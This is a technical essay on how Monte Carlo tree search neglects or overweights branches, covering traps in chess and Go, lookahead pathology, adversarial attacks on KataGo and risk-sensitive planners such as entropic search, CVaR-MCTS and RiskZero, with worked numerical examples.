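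According to the presentation of *Uncertainty-Guided Exploration for Efficient AlphaZero Training*, when a deeper search changed the best move, the new choice was one of the shorter search's top three runners-up 79% of the time. The other 21% came from further down the list, where moves are more severely neglected and branching to runners-up is less likely to reach them.

### Different runs, different openings

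If early luck can decide which moves survive, separate training runs should sometimes settle on different ones. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) compares four versions of AlphaZero trained from different random seeds. In the Ruy Lopez, a common chess opening, each version settled on one of two main replies for Black, the Berlin Defence (3...Nf6) or the older 3...a6. *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* reports that AlphaZero strongly preferred the Berlin, which made its choice of openings narrower in standard chess than in a variant without castling.

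A very small difference in evaluation is enough to produce such a preference. Suppose two replies each start with a prior of 50% and the network rates one 0.02 higher, a difference of one percentage point in the chance of winning. In a search of 800 simulations with c = 1.5, the higher-rated reply gets 59% of the visits. If the network learns these shares exactly and the evaluations stay the same, its share rises to 67% in the second cycle, 75% in the third and about 97% in the tenth.

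The choice of reply is path-dependent, but there is no sign that this did any harm, since the 2021 paper reports no major theoretical difference between the two. The path dependence also doesn't show that either reply had lost all its visits. Even with the favourite at 97%, the other reply gets about 26 visits per search, so if its evaluation later rose to 0.02 above the favourite's, the same process would run in reverse. A reply that no longer gets any visits would first need the noise, or a change in what the network learns from other positions, to bring it some.

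## Missed refutations, and why neglect can also make a planner reckless

In a two-player game, half of the decisions in the tree are the opponent's. The search chooses them by the same rule, applied from the opponent's side, so a reply that looks bad for the opponent gets few visits. If that reply is really the opponent's best, the planner overrates its own position and may choose a losing move.

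### One refutation among thirty replies

Suppose the planner can choose a safe move worth 0.5 or a bold move to which the opponent has 30 replies. After 29 of them, the planner's position is worth 0.6. The other reply is a sacrifice that forces a win for the opponent, so the bold move is worth 0. The sacrifice looks like a blunder at first, so the search's first four evaluations below it give the planner 0.9. From the fifth evaluation on, the search finds the opponent's win and returns 0.

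From the opponent's side, the ordinary replies are worth 0.4 and the sacrifice seems to be worth 0.1. UCT tries every reply once and then rarely tries the sacrifice again. The table gives the waits for c = 0.2.

| Visit to the sacrifice | Visits to the bold move by then |
| --- | --- |
| 2nd | about 230 |
| 3rd | about 1,300 |
| 4th | about 6,100 |
| 5th | about 28,700 |

In a search of 10,000 simulations, the bold move gets all but about 33, and the sacrifice gets four. The search values the bold move at 0.60 and plays it.

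A longer search recovers slowly. After the fifth visit, the simulated opponent switches to the sacrifice almost at once, but the bold move already has 28,700 results averaging 0.6, and it takes about 5,700 losses to lower that average to 0.5. As the average falls, the search also sends more and more simulations to the safe move, and the planner doesn't change its choice until about simulation 69,000.

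With c = √2, the sacrifice gets its fifth visit by about the 175th visit to the bold move, and the bold move's average falls below 0.5 after roughly 500 visits. A planner that sampled all 30 replies equally would reach the fifth visit slightly sooner, after 150 visits or fewer, but it would never reject the bold move because it would value that move at about 0.58, the average over all the replies. A planner therefore needs to find the refutation and then concentrate its visits on it.

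If the planner were choosing among those 30 moves instead, with the values reversed, the same delay would make it underrate its position by 0.6 rather than overrate it by 0.6. PUCT may never visit a reply with a low prior.

### Traps in chess and Go

*On Adversarial Search Spaces and Sampling-Based Planning* (Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman, 2010) formally defines such positions. A level-k trap is a position, reached by a player's own mistake, from which the opponent can force a win within k plies (a ply is one move by one side). In chess, a level-3 trap lets the opponent force checkmate in two moves. Minimax search, which assumes best play by both sides and examines every line to a fixed depth, is certain to find a level-k trap if it looks k + 1 plies ahead.

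Ramanujan and his co-authors measured how common traps are by checking positions from 200 grandmaster games and from 200 games in which a third of the moves were random. After 47 plies, the player to move had at least one way into a shallow trap in about 12% of the grandmaster positions and 15% of the others. These figures include blunders that any program would avoid, so they measure how often a trap exists rather than how often it is tempting. They did not count traps in Go, but they argue that shallow traps are very unlikely there because the result depends on territory across the whole board, whereas a chess game can end abruptly when one king is lost.

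The next test compared UCT's estimates for a trap move with those for good moves. UCT used random playouts and searched about as many nodes as minimax needed to find the trap. Values ranged from −1 to +1, and a trap move's true value was −1. On this scale, UCT's exploration constant of 0.4, the best value in preliminary tests, is equivalent to the 0.2 in the example above. The table gives the results for one chess position at each level.

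| Trap level | UCT's best move | Minimax's best move | Trap move |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | −0.083 | −0.092 | −0.250 |
| 3 | +0.020 | +0.013 | −0.012 |
| 5 | −0.056 | −0.063 | −0.066 |
| 7 | +0.011 | +0.009 | +0.004 |

UCT ranked the trap move last every time. But at level 5 it scored this forced loss only 0.003 below minimax's best move, so a little bad luck could reverse the order.

UCT missed the deeper traps because it failed to settle on the opponent's winning line after the trap move, not because it gave the trap move itself too few visits. Ramanujan and colleagues tested this by starting the search inside the trap, so that every simulation passed through it. At level 3, the estimate soon fell to −1. At levels 5 and 7, it stayed above −0.15 even after ten times as many nodes as minimax needed, although some runs at level 7 did find the win. UCT also searched too deep, with nearly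 70% of its simulations in the level-5 trap going beyond the depth at which the win was available.

Random playouts could explain part of this, because two random players will usually miss a forced win. A second 2010 paper by the same team, *Understanding Sampling Style Adversarial Search Methods*, replaced the playouts with the evaluation function of the program GNU Chess. This made UCT much stronger but did not fix the problem. Even with 50,000 iterations, UCT played only about as well as a minimax search two plies deep with the same function.

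That paper also examines soft traps, in which the opponent gains a significant advantage but does not win the game outright. In 26 of 50 grandmaster games, two-ply and eight-ply searches gave significantly different values for the best move at least once. In one example, Black follows a two-ply search and moves the king to the corner to escape check, and White then advances a pawn and traps a rook.

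Early luck also affects how long UCT takes to converge. The same paper describes experiments on artificial trees in which one first move wins and the other loses, but the outcomes below the losing move look better on average. The table shows how many iterations UCT needed before its value for the starting position settled near a win, depending on whether its first estimates ranked the two moves correctly.

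| Planner's winning plan | Opponent's refutation of the wrong move | Correct first ranking | Wrong first ranking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shallow | Shallow | 36 | 148 |
| Shallow | Deep | 560 | 3,800 |
| Deep | Deep | 30,000 | 33,000 |

A wrong start cost the most when the winning plan was easy to find and the refutation was hard to find. If both were deep, the search took so long anyway that the first estimates hardly mattered. The paper attributes part of the delay to average backups. A node with n visits and an average of v needs another

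$$n\,\frac{\tau - v}{1-\tau}$$

perfect results to raise its average to a target τ. The same arithmetic, with losses instead of wins, gives the 5,700 visits in the example with the sacrifice.

Ramanujan and Selman (2011), in *Trade-Offs in Sampling-Based Adversarial Planning*, tested whether early endings make a game hard for UCT. They used Mancala, a board game that both UCT and minimax play well. A version of UCT played minimax until more than 0.3% of the positions in minimax's search tree were finished games, and then a deep minimax search took over both sides. UCT won more often in these shortened games than in complete ones, at every depth of opposing search and on both board sizes. This supports the idea that nearby endings are UCT's weak point, though having a strong player finish the game would also hide any other endgame weakness UCT had.

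### Optimistic moves

A trap is most dangerous when the move that leads into it looks attractive. In *Game-Tree Properties and MCTS Performance*, Finnsson and Björnsson call a move "optimistic" if it achieves a very good result unless the opponent finds the immediate refutation. A random reply is usually not the refutation, so the move's average reward is high.

They built an example in a variant of Breakthrough, a game in which pawns race to the far side of the board. White has a slow but certain win in the centre. White can also advance a pawn on the left, which wins at once unless Black captures the pawn. If Black does capture it, Black wins the game. Black has a similar tempting move on the right.

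With six pawns per side in the centre, the search chose the losing advance in at least 73% of 1,000 runs at every budget from 500,000 to 10 million node expansions. At 25 and 50 million it no longer chose the advance, but in at least 99% of runs it missed the win and defended against Black's tempting move, which was no real threat.

The same misjudgement therefore made White reckless at one budget and needlessly cautious at another. Until the search found Black's refutation, it overrated White's attack. After finding that reply, it still missed White's refutation of Black's attack, one ply deeper, so White spent a move preventing that attack.

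Fewer replies made the problem much easier. With four central pawns per side, the search usually found the win by 25 million expansions, and with two it did so by 2.5 million. With one pawn, it was right at the smallest budget tested.

Finnsson and Björnsson used the theoretical exploration constant of √2, so a small constant can't explain these errors. With that much exploration, the search probably found the capture early, but it kept averaging in the results of weaker replies. Its random playouts also didn't reliably follow up the capture.

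### When more search makes decisions worse

Nguyen and Ramanujan (2024), in *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, found artificial games in which UCT gets worse the longer it searches, an effect that researchers had observed in minimax in the 1980s.

Every position in these games is a win for one side. If the player to move is losing, all moves lose. If the player is winning, one move is sure to keep the win, and each of the others loses it with probability γ, called the critical rate. For each combination of settings, Nguyen and Ramanujan generated 500 games 50 plies deep, gave UCT between 10 and 100,000 iterations, and counted how often it picked a winning move. They evaluated positions with random scores drawn from distributions that matched the accuracy of the chess engine Stockfish without lookahead.

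At γ = 1, where every inferior move loses, more search made decisions worse for every number of moves per position, exploration constant and evaluation method in the main tests. At γ = 0.9, this happened mostly when positions had many moves and the exploration constant was large. At γ = 0.5, the effect almost disappeared.

The reason is that good and bad moves lead to increasingly similar mixtures of positions. Take one winning and one losing move at the root, and compare the share of won positions below each. The difference starts at 1, and with b moves per position, each further ply multiplies it by

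$$k = 1 - \gamma\left(1 - \frac{1}{b}\right).$$

With γ = 1 and 30 moves, k is 1/30, so three plies further down the difference is one part in 27,000. With γ = 0.5, it is still about 14%. As an evenly spread search deepens, it averages over more positions that contain almost no information about the first move, so a ten-node search has an advantage because it averages over few of them.

The cause here is too much exploration, the opposite of neglect. Nguyen and Ramanujan prove that the effect occurs at γ = 1, even with perfect evaluations, if UCT has a budget of N nodes and an exploration constant of at least √(N³/(2 ln N)). For 1,000 nodes, that is about 8,500, which forces UCT to search every line equally. The effect also appeared in their experiments with far smaller constants, so raising the constant to prevent neglect can do harm in some games.

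Chess is probably not one of them. In their samples, 40% to 50% of chess positions had a critical rate above 0.9, but they counted a position as won or lost by the sign of Stockfish's evaluation, so a harmless move that takes a nearly equal position from slightly positive to slightly negative counts as a losing mistake. Deeper search also made minimax worse in their games, especially when γ was at least 0.7, whereas it was a major reason for the success of chess computers. They leave open whether UCT has this problem in any real game.

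### Proofs, minimax values and better playouts

The simplest defence against traps is to stop averaging results that are certain. A program called MCTS-Solver marks a move as lost if the opponent has a winning reply, and as won if every reply loses. If the sacrifice in the example had ended the game immediately, one visit would have proved the bold move lost, whatever its average. But a proof has to cover every defence. In a level-5 trap, the losing side moves twice before the end, so if it has 30 legal moves each time, the proof must cover 900 lines. The search also has to reach the end of the game, which it can't do for a soft trap.

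Minimax-style backups don't need a finished game. Lanctot, Winands and colleagues (2014), in *Monte Carlo Tree Search with Heuristic Evaluations using Implicit Minimax Backups*, store two values for each move, the usual average X̄ and a value v obtained by minimax from the evaluation function. The search then replaces the average in the UCT formula with

$$(1-\alpha)\,\bar X + \alpha v.$$

With α = 0.4, the bold move's value in the example would fall from 0.60 to 0.36 as soon as the search found the forced win, and new simulations would go to the safe move. As with maximum backups, the search would not find the win any sooner. A program that plays the most-visited move would still need tens of thousands more simulations to switch to the safe move.

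In Breakthrough, the program using the combined value won 82.3% of games against the same program without it. In Lines of Action, where players try to connect all their pieces, it won about 60% to 64%, but the advantage almost vanished when both programs also used a built-in preference for certain types of move. The combined value gave no significant improvement in Chinese Checkers or Hearts.

The original motivation for this method was avoiding traps, but Lanctot and colleagues concluded that traps probably didn't explain its success. They tried and failed to construct a Breakthrough position in which the method avoided a trap that standard search fell into. Their playouts always took an immediate win, prevented an immediate loss and favoured captures of undefended pieces, which seemed to be enough to avoid such traps. In their experience, even a program with random playouts could handle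 shallow traps if it also used MCTS-Solver.

This doesn't contradict Finnsson and Björnsson's result, since their program used uniformly random playouts and had no solver. It suggests that tests of plain UCT overstate how vulnerable a well-built program is. But failing to construct an example is weak evidence, and Breakthrough has simpler tactics than chess.

Ramanujan and Selman found that minimax backups also helped in Mancala. Using an evaluation function, UCT with minimax backups matched ordinary UCT at 500 node expansions and outperformed it at larger budgets. In *Search traps in MCTS and chess* (2017), the chess engine programmer Shawul reported that a tree-search engine without playouts still took very long to explore lines that began with a weak-looking move, such as a queen sacrifice. Minimax backups gave steadier scores and seemed better at tactics, but Shawul's evidence was informal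 and included only one published game.

### Lee Sedol's move 78

AlphaGo's only loss in its 2016 match against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, is a famous case of a program overlooking a reply. AlphaGo had won the first three games and was ahead in the fourth when Lee played a wedge in the centre at move 78. According to DeepMind, AlphaGo's network had estimated the chance of a human playing that move at about one in 10,000.

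Under PUCT with the settings used earlier, a move with a prior that low might not get its first visit until the position had received millions. So AlphaGo may have entered the position without examining Lee's best reply.

But neglect of move 78 can't explain what happened next. Once Lee had played it, its prior no longer mattered, because AlphaGo's next search started from the resulting position. According to Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, AlphaGo made its mistake at move 79, when its value network still estimated its chance of winning at about 70%. That estimate didn't collapse until around move 87.

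This comes close to the earlier test of forcing visits onto a neglected move. After Lee played move 78, AlphaGo had to search the resulting position, and its evaluation stayed high. More visits to the move beforehand would therefore probably not have revealed the danger. Either the value network misjudged the position, or the search also neglected Lee's later moves. A rerun with the same network and a much wider search could help show which explanation is right. Hassabis's account also implies that AlphaGo had a better reply at move 79, so the wedge may not have been a true refutation.

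### Attacks on KataGo

Losses to a deliberate attack provide more evidence because researchers can repeat them with different amounts of search. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program solely to beat KataGo. The program, which is weak at ordinary Go, lets KataGo form a large ring of stones around one of its own groups and then surrounds the ring. KataGo usually treats the ring as safe until it is too late to save it.

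The attack won more than 97% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits per move, a setting that makes KataGo stronger than any human. At ten million visits per move, KataGo still lost about 72%. More search helped, so part of the problem was that shorter searches did not find the danger in time. But under PUCT, visits to a low-reward move grow with the square root of the total, so increasing the total about 2,400 times should give a neglected capture about 49 times as many visits. The increase prevented only about a quarter of the losses, which suggests that the network's evaluations were also wrong.

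The attack also succeeds against KataGo's network without any search, which supports the same conclusion. But the network supplies both the priors and the evaluations, and a low prior for the capturing moves would make the search reach them later even if the evaluations were sound. The win rates alone can't show how much the priors and the evaluations each contributed to the failure.

KataGo's developers responded by adding positions with these rings to its training. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tom Tseng and colleagues tested this defence and two others. One trained KataGo repeatedly against new attackers, and the other replaced its usual type of network with a vision transformer. Some of the defences stopped the known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all three, mostly with other versions of the ring.

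Retraining could stop a known attack without any change to the selection rule, which is further evidence that the network was at fault. But retraining also changes the priors, so this doesn't rule out neglect. None of the three defences directly tested a search that gives more visits to replies to which the network gives a low prior.

### Disasters that depend on chance

A planner can also overlook a danger that no opponent chooses. Suppose that a move normally gains 1 point but has a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing 2,000, while a safe move gains nothing. The risky move's expected result is about −1. If the search gives it 300 visits and samples each outcome according to its probability, the chance of never seeing the disaster is

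$$0.999^{300} \approx 74\%.$$

In those searches, the move's average is exactly 1 and the planner plays it. If the disaster comes up once, the average is about −5.7, which makes the move look much worse than it is.

UCB1 and PUCT select which moves to try, but the outcome of each trial is random. For a given number of visits, the probability of missing the disaster is therefore the same under every selection rule. It is 37% after 1,000 visits and 5% after 3,000. Neglect matters only because it can reduce the number of visits. If just 94 simulations reach the risky move, the search misses the disaster 91% of the time.

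The disaster has the same chance of appearing on every visit, unlike a refutation that the search avoids. UCT keeps returning to the move while it looks good, so a longer search will probably correct the mistake.

If the planner knows the possible outcomes and their probabilities, it can evaluate each one and weight the results, so that even a single visit to the disaster counts correctly. When there are too many outcomes for that, it can sample the disaster more often. For example, it could sample the disaster in 10% of visits and give each of those results a hundredth of its usual weight. The search would then almost certainly see the disaster within 300 visits, and its estimate would still be right on average. Both methods depend on a model that includes the disaster. Without one, even a planner designed to give rare losses extra weight can't account for a loss it has never sampled.

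## Planners built to a stated attitude to risk

Biased sampling can make a planner cautious by accident. A designer who wants a cautious planner has to define caution, usually by replacing the average reward with a score that accounts for the spread of results or the worst results.

### Three scores for one gamble

Suppose a steady move always gains 5 points, while a risky move gains 10 points 90% of the time and loses 20 otherwise. The risky move averages 7 points, so a planner that maximises the average picks it.

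A mean-variance score subtracts a chosen multiple of the variance from the average. The risky move has a variance of 81, so a multiple of 0.05 lowers its score to 2.95, and the planner picks the steady move.

The entropic risk measure converts each result X into exp(−βX), averages these numbers and converts the average back into points:

$$-\frac{1}{\beta}\ln \mathbb{E}\left[e^{-\beta X}\right].$$

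The exponential gives losses much more weight than gains. The score is almost the plain average when β is close to zero, and it approaches the worst possible result as β grows.

The third score is CVaR, the average over the worst share of results, here the worst half. For the risky move, one in five of those results is a loss of 20 and the rest are gains of 10, so its CVaR is 4.

| Score | Steady move | Risky move |
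| --- | --- | --- |
| Average | 5 | 7 |
| Average minus 0.05 × variance | 5 | 2.95 |
| Entropic, β = 0.01 | 5 | 6.56 |
| Entropic, β = 0.05 | 5 | 4.03 |
| CVaR, worst half | 5 | 4 |
| CVaR, worst 10% | 5 | −20 |

The mean-variance score is flawed because it penalises good surprises as well as bad ones. A free lottery ticket that pays 100 one time in ten has an average of 10 and a variance of 900. Its score is −35, below the 0 for having no ticket, so the planner would turn it down. If one move always does at least as well as another, the other two measures never rank it lower. But CVaR leaves out all outcomes above its cut-off, so the risky move's last entry would still be −20 even if its usual gain were 1,000.

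### Why points already won can matter

A planner that maximises average reward can ignore points already won, because they add the same amount to every option. This reasoning fails for CVaR. Suppose a coin toss gives the planner either 10 points or nothing, and the planner then chooses between the steady and the risky move. Its aim is to maximise the average of the worst half of final totals.

| After winning the toss | After losing the toss | Average of the worst half |
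| --- | --- | --- |
| Steady | Steady | 5 |
| Steady | Risky | 7 |
| Risky | Steady | 3.5 |
| Risky | Risky | 5 |

The best plan gambles only after a lost toss, even though the same two moves are available after a win. Under this plan, the worst half of the totals are those that follow a lost toss, so the planner does best by raising their average. A search that maximised CVaR separately at each node would compare 5 with 4, pick the steady move both times and end with 5. CVaR is not time-consistent, meaning that the plan that is best at the start may no longer look best when its later steps arrive. Mean-variance scores have a similar problem, because the variance of the total depends on how far apart the branches are as well as on the spread within each.

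One solution is to fix a cut-off and penalize the planner for every point by which its final total falls short. With a cut-off of 10, the steady move falls short by 5 after a lost toss. The risky move falls short by 30 one time in ten, or 3 on average, so the planner chooses the risky move. After a won toss, only the risky move can fall short, so the planner chooses the steady one. The planner can average these penalties in the ordinary way, but it has to find the right cut-off. It also needs a separate node for each total with which a position can be reached, so each node gets fewer visits.

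The entropic measure avoids the problem. Ten points already won multiply every exp(−βX) by the same factor, and the logarithm turns that factor back into ten points added to each score. With β = 0.05, the moves score 5 and 4.03 after a lost toss and 15 and 14.03 after a won one, so the steady move scores higher in both cases. The search can therefore summarise everything below a node in one number, as it does with averages. *Entropic Risk-Aware Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Santos, Silvestrin and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the only risk measure that planners can break down node by node. If a planner discounts later rewards, β has to be multiplied by the discount factor at each step.

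### How few visits reach the tail

Any planner whose scores depend on bad outcomes has to estimate those outcomes from a small part of its data. In the earlier example, the trailing branches received about 94, 17 and 5 visits at successive levels, so the worst 10% of their results would be about nine results, two results and half a result.

Errors then occur in both directions. After five visits to the risky move above, there is a 59% chance that the search has seen no loss, in which case every score in the table would favour that move. If a loss does come early, a tail score takes much longer to recover than an average. For example, a move might gain 10 points in 99 cases out of 100 and lose 20 in the other. Its CVaR for the worst 10% is 7, so a planner using that measure should prefer it to the steady move, which scores 5. Suppose the first trial loses, the search turns away from the move,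 and all later trials win. The move's average is back to 5 after six visits, but its estimated CVaR takes 60 visits to reach 5, because the loss makes up a ten times larger share of the worst 10% than of the whole sample.

An early variance-based planner made the first kind of error. In *Risk-aware Planning in BDI Agents* (2016), Killough, Bauters and colleagues modified UCT to report an average and a variance for each action, and to pass the variance of the least risky follow-up up the tree. An action that the search had never sampled had a recorded variance of zero, so it looked safe. Their remedy was to ignore follow-ups with no samples and to simulate each new action's immediate outcome a set number of times before judging it, which gives every new branch some evidence about its risk at once. A branch can still get credit for the high rewards of one continuation and the low variance of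 another.

### Entropic tree search

Santos and colleagues built the entropic measure into the search itself. They work with costs, so lower is better and the signs in the formula change. For each action at a node, the program keeps a list of the total costs x₁ to xₙ that followed it. After trying every action once, it picks the one with the lowest value of

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\ln\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} e^{\beta x_t}\right) - c\,\frac{N^{1/4}}{\sqrt{n}},$$

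where N is the number of visits to the node. Each simulation runs to a fixed depth, and the program then goes back up the path and adds the cost from each point onwards to the list there.

The first term replaces the average, and the second replaces UCB1's logarithmic bonus with the square-root bonus that Tolpin and Shimony used at the root. For a given gap, visits to a trailing branch then grow with the square root of the total instead of its logarithm. This reduces the neglect of such branches, but the improvement comes from the bonus and would also help a planner that used averages.

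The paper proves that the estimate at the root converges to the best achievable entropic cost. The error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, but its constant factor grows exponentially with β. A separate bound gives a number of independent samples that is enough to estimate one branch. The table applies this bound to costs between −1 and 1, for an error of at most 0.1 with 95% confidence. The last column is a rough normal approximation for the least favourable distribution of costs.

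| β | Enough by the paper's bound | Rough actual need |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | about 6,600 | about 390 |
| 1 | about 8.8 million | about 530 |
| 5 | about 7 × 10²⁰ | about 85,000 |

The bound greatly overstates the number of samples needed for mild risk aversion, which is hardly more than estimating an average would take. Strong risk aversion needs many samples by either calculation, because the score can then depend on a loss that occurs once in 22,000 trials.

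There is a similar gap between the convergence theorem and the program that Santos and colleagues tested. The proof uses an exploration constant of at least 2S·exp(4βR), where S is the number of states and costs lie between −R and R. For four states and βR = 1, this minimum is about 437, whereas the tests used √2.

Those tests used a problem with four states. A safe action leads to a state with a cost of 5, and a risky one to a state with a cost of either 1 or 20. The table gives the entropic cost after 1,000 simulations per decision, over 100 runs. The comparison method, which Conor Hayes and four co-authors proposed in 2023, keeps track of the cost so far and applies the exponential only at the end.

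| β | Exact solution | Entropic tree search | Cost-tracking search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 1.88 | 1.45 | 2.02 |
| 0.5 | 2.06 | 2.03 | 2.24 |
| 1.0 | 2.09 | 2.03 | 2.23 |

No planner can beat the exact solution, so the lower figures for entropic tree search must be sampling noise, and the confidence intervals do overlap. The cost-tracking search was clearly worse at the two higher settings. However, the problem has just one important choice, between two actions, so it hardly tests whether the search neglects branches.

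A larger tree could expose a weakness that the entropic score shares with averaging. A node's list includes the results of exploratory moves that the planner would never play, and the exponential gives the bad results extra weight. Suppose β = 1, and 99 simulations through a branch have a cost of 1 while one poor exploratory choice has a cost of 10. The average is 1.09, but the entropic score is 5.41. With only one such result in 10,000, the score would still be 1.59. A branch with a good main line and a few terrible alternatives may therefore keep a poor score for a long time.

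*Risk-Aware General-Utility Markov Decision Processes* (2026) extends tree search that uses the entropic risk measure to goals that depend on how often the planner visits each state, such as exploring widely or imitating a demonstration. It again proves that the search can solve these problems to any desired accuracy.

### Tail-risk-safe tree search

Zhang, Ghosh and Lan (2025), in *Tail-Risk-Safe Monte Carlo Tree Search under PAC-Level Guarantees*, keep reward and danger separate. Their planner, CVaR-MCTS, maximises average reward on the condition that the CVaR of total cost stays within a budget. With one kind of cost, the score of an action is

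$$Q + b_R\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{1+n}} - \lambda\left(\widehat{\text{CVaR}} + b_C\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{1+n}} - B\right).$$

Here Q is the average reward, B is the remaining budget at the node, b_R and b_C are exploration constants, and λ is the weight given to risk. After each simulation, the program updates Q, the CVaR estimate, λ and B along the path. λ rises when the estimated CVaR exceeds the budget and falls when it doesn't.

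In principle, a budget that depends on the costs incurred so far is the right response to the problem in the toss example. The paper describes B this way, but its update formula subtracts the action's estimated CVaR instead of the actual cost.

The two square-root terms have opposite signs, so they combine into a bonus with the constant b_R − λb_C, which becomes negative once λ exceeds b_R/b_C. If b_R = b_C = √2 and λ = 2, and two actions have identical estimates but one has 100 visits and the other five, the action with five visits scores 0.94 lower. Its penalty grows as the search visits the other action, and the search returns to it only if the other action's estimates get worse or λ falls. When danger is the main concern, the rule can therefore neglect the branches whose danger is most uncertain. The paper's regret proof assumes that λ stays at or below 1 when there is one constraint,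 in which case the bonus could reach zero but not turn negative, but the update formula does not impose this limit.

This conflicts with what the safety guarantee needs. Zhang and colleagues prove that the true CVaR exceeds the budget by at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, if the estimates are within budget and every internal node has at least

$$\frac{4\ln(2/\delta)}{q^2\varepsilon^2}$$

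visits, where q is the share of worst outcomes. For the worst 10%, an error of 0.1 and 95% confidence, each node needs about 148,000 visits. Hoeffding's inequality gives 185 for an average cost on the same scale. Nothing in the selection rule makes the search deliver that many visits to each node.

A second version, W-MCTS, adds a safety margin to each CVaR estimate to allow for small samples. The margin is proportional to 1/√N, where N is the number of visits to the node, not to the action. An action with three visits therefore has the same margin as a sibling with 3,000, and the margin cancels when the search compares them. The regret proof uses the action's own count instead.

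The proof of W-MCTS's safety guarantee also contains an error. When bounding the chance that a CVaR estimate is off by more than a given amount, it uses the total number of results instead of the number in the tail, which makes the bound too small. For the worst 10% of 1,000 samples, the paper's bound is two in a million, but using only the 100 results in the tail gives about 13%.

The experimental results look much better than the theory. In a grid world with hazards, both new planners brought CVaR below the limit within 2,000 episodes, but plain tree search never did. Zhang and colleagues then compared seven algorithms on four simulated driving tasks, with 30 runs each, and the highway results are typical.

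| Planner | Average reward | Average cost | CVaR of cost, worst 10% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain tree search | 0.414 | 0.573 | 0.695 |
| CVaR-MCTS | 0.763 | 0.221 | 0.298 |
| W-MCTS | 0.836 | 0.148 | 0.236 |

The tail measure probably doesn't explain all of this. A planner that maximises only reward should earn at least as much as one that must also meet a safety limit, provided that it searches well. Plain tree search earned half as much as W-MCTS, so its search was probably poor for some other reason. The limit is also hard to interpret. The budget was 4 for a 20-step drive, or 0.2 per step. If the reported CVaRs are totals, plain tree search was well within the budget too, and if they are averages per step, both new planners exceeded it.

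### RiskZero

In MuZero, as *OptionZero* (2025) describes it, one network encodes the current observation, a second predicts how actions change that encoding, and a third makes the predictions that guide a PUCT search. A model trained for this purpose only has to get averages right. It could represent the risky move above as 7, which is useless to a planner that must account for the possible loss of 20. *Distributional Model Equivalence for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* proves more generally that models good enough for planning optimally by averages may not be good enough for planning with risk.

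*RiskZero* (Yassin and Wen, 2026) therefore trains networks to predict whole distributions. Its method covers a family of risk measures that includes CVaR.

1. The program draws a set of possible values for the reward collected before the current position.
2. It descends the tree and draws a set of possible rewards for each step.
3. At the leaf, it draws a set of possible values for the rest of the episode.
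4. It adds the first draws from each set together, then the second draws, and so on, which gives a set of possible totals.
5. It sorts these totals, averages them with extra weight on the worst ones, and backs up the result.

This weighted average replaces the ordinary one. RiskZero explores with the Gumbel search of Danihelka and colleagues, which allocates visits at the root by sequential halving. In RiskZero's tests, this search worked better than a conventional tree search.

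The number of tail samples no longer depends on the number of visits. If the program makes 100 draws, one visit to a branch gives ten results in the worst 10%. But these results are predictions, only as good as the network's training on similar positions. If training games rarely include a move, the network may have learned little about how badly it can turn out, and further draws would repeat the same error. Starvation then occurs in training instead of search, and the convergence proof avoids it by assuming that every history keeps a positive probability of occurring.

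The proof also covers only stationary policies, which don't change their choice in a given situation over time. The method assumes that actions have deterministic effects on the position, and Yassin and Wen leave random changes to the position for later work. They report that RiskZero consistently outperformed other risk-sensitive methods, both on tasks designed to test risk-sensitive learning from images and on larger combinatorial problems.

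### Exploring uncertainty and avoiding risk

Variance-aware exploration, as in PUCT-V, treats high variance as a reason to visit a branch more often, whereas a risk-averse planner chooses such a branch less often because it counts the variance itself against the branch.

*Risk-Averse Zero-Order Trajectory Optimization* (Vlastelica, Blaes and colleagues, 2022) describes a planner for control tasks that treats two kinds of uncertainty in opposite ways. The planner is optimistic about epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of data, and pessimistic about aleatoric uncertainty, the variability that would remain even with unlimited data. The experiments indicate that keeping the two separate is essential for good performance.

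A tree search could do the same. If the risky move from the start of this section gets its mean-variance score of 2.95 plus an exploration bonus of two standard errors, or 18/√n after n visits, it scores above the steady move's 5 until it has had 78 visits. This assumes, for simplicity, that the estimates are accurate and that the steady move needs no bonus because its result is certain. By then the search has probably sampled about eight losses, so it has good evidence when it switches to the steady move. Under the rule in CVaR-MCTS, by contrast, a lack of data about costs counts further against a move.

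A planner that explores in this way should make its final choice by the risk score without the bonus. If the search in this example stopped after 100 simulations and, like AlphaZero, played the most-visited move, it would pick the risky move because it had visited that move most often while investigating it.
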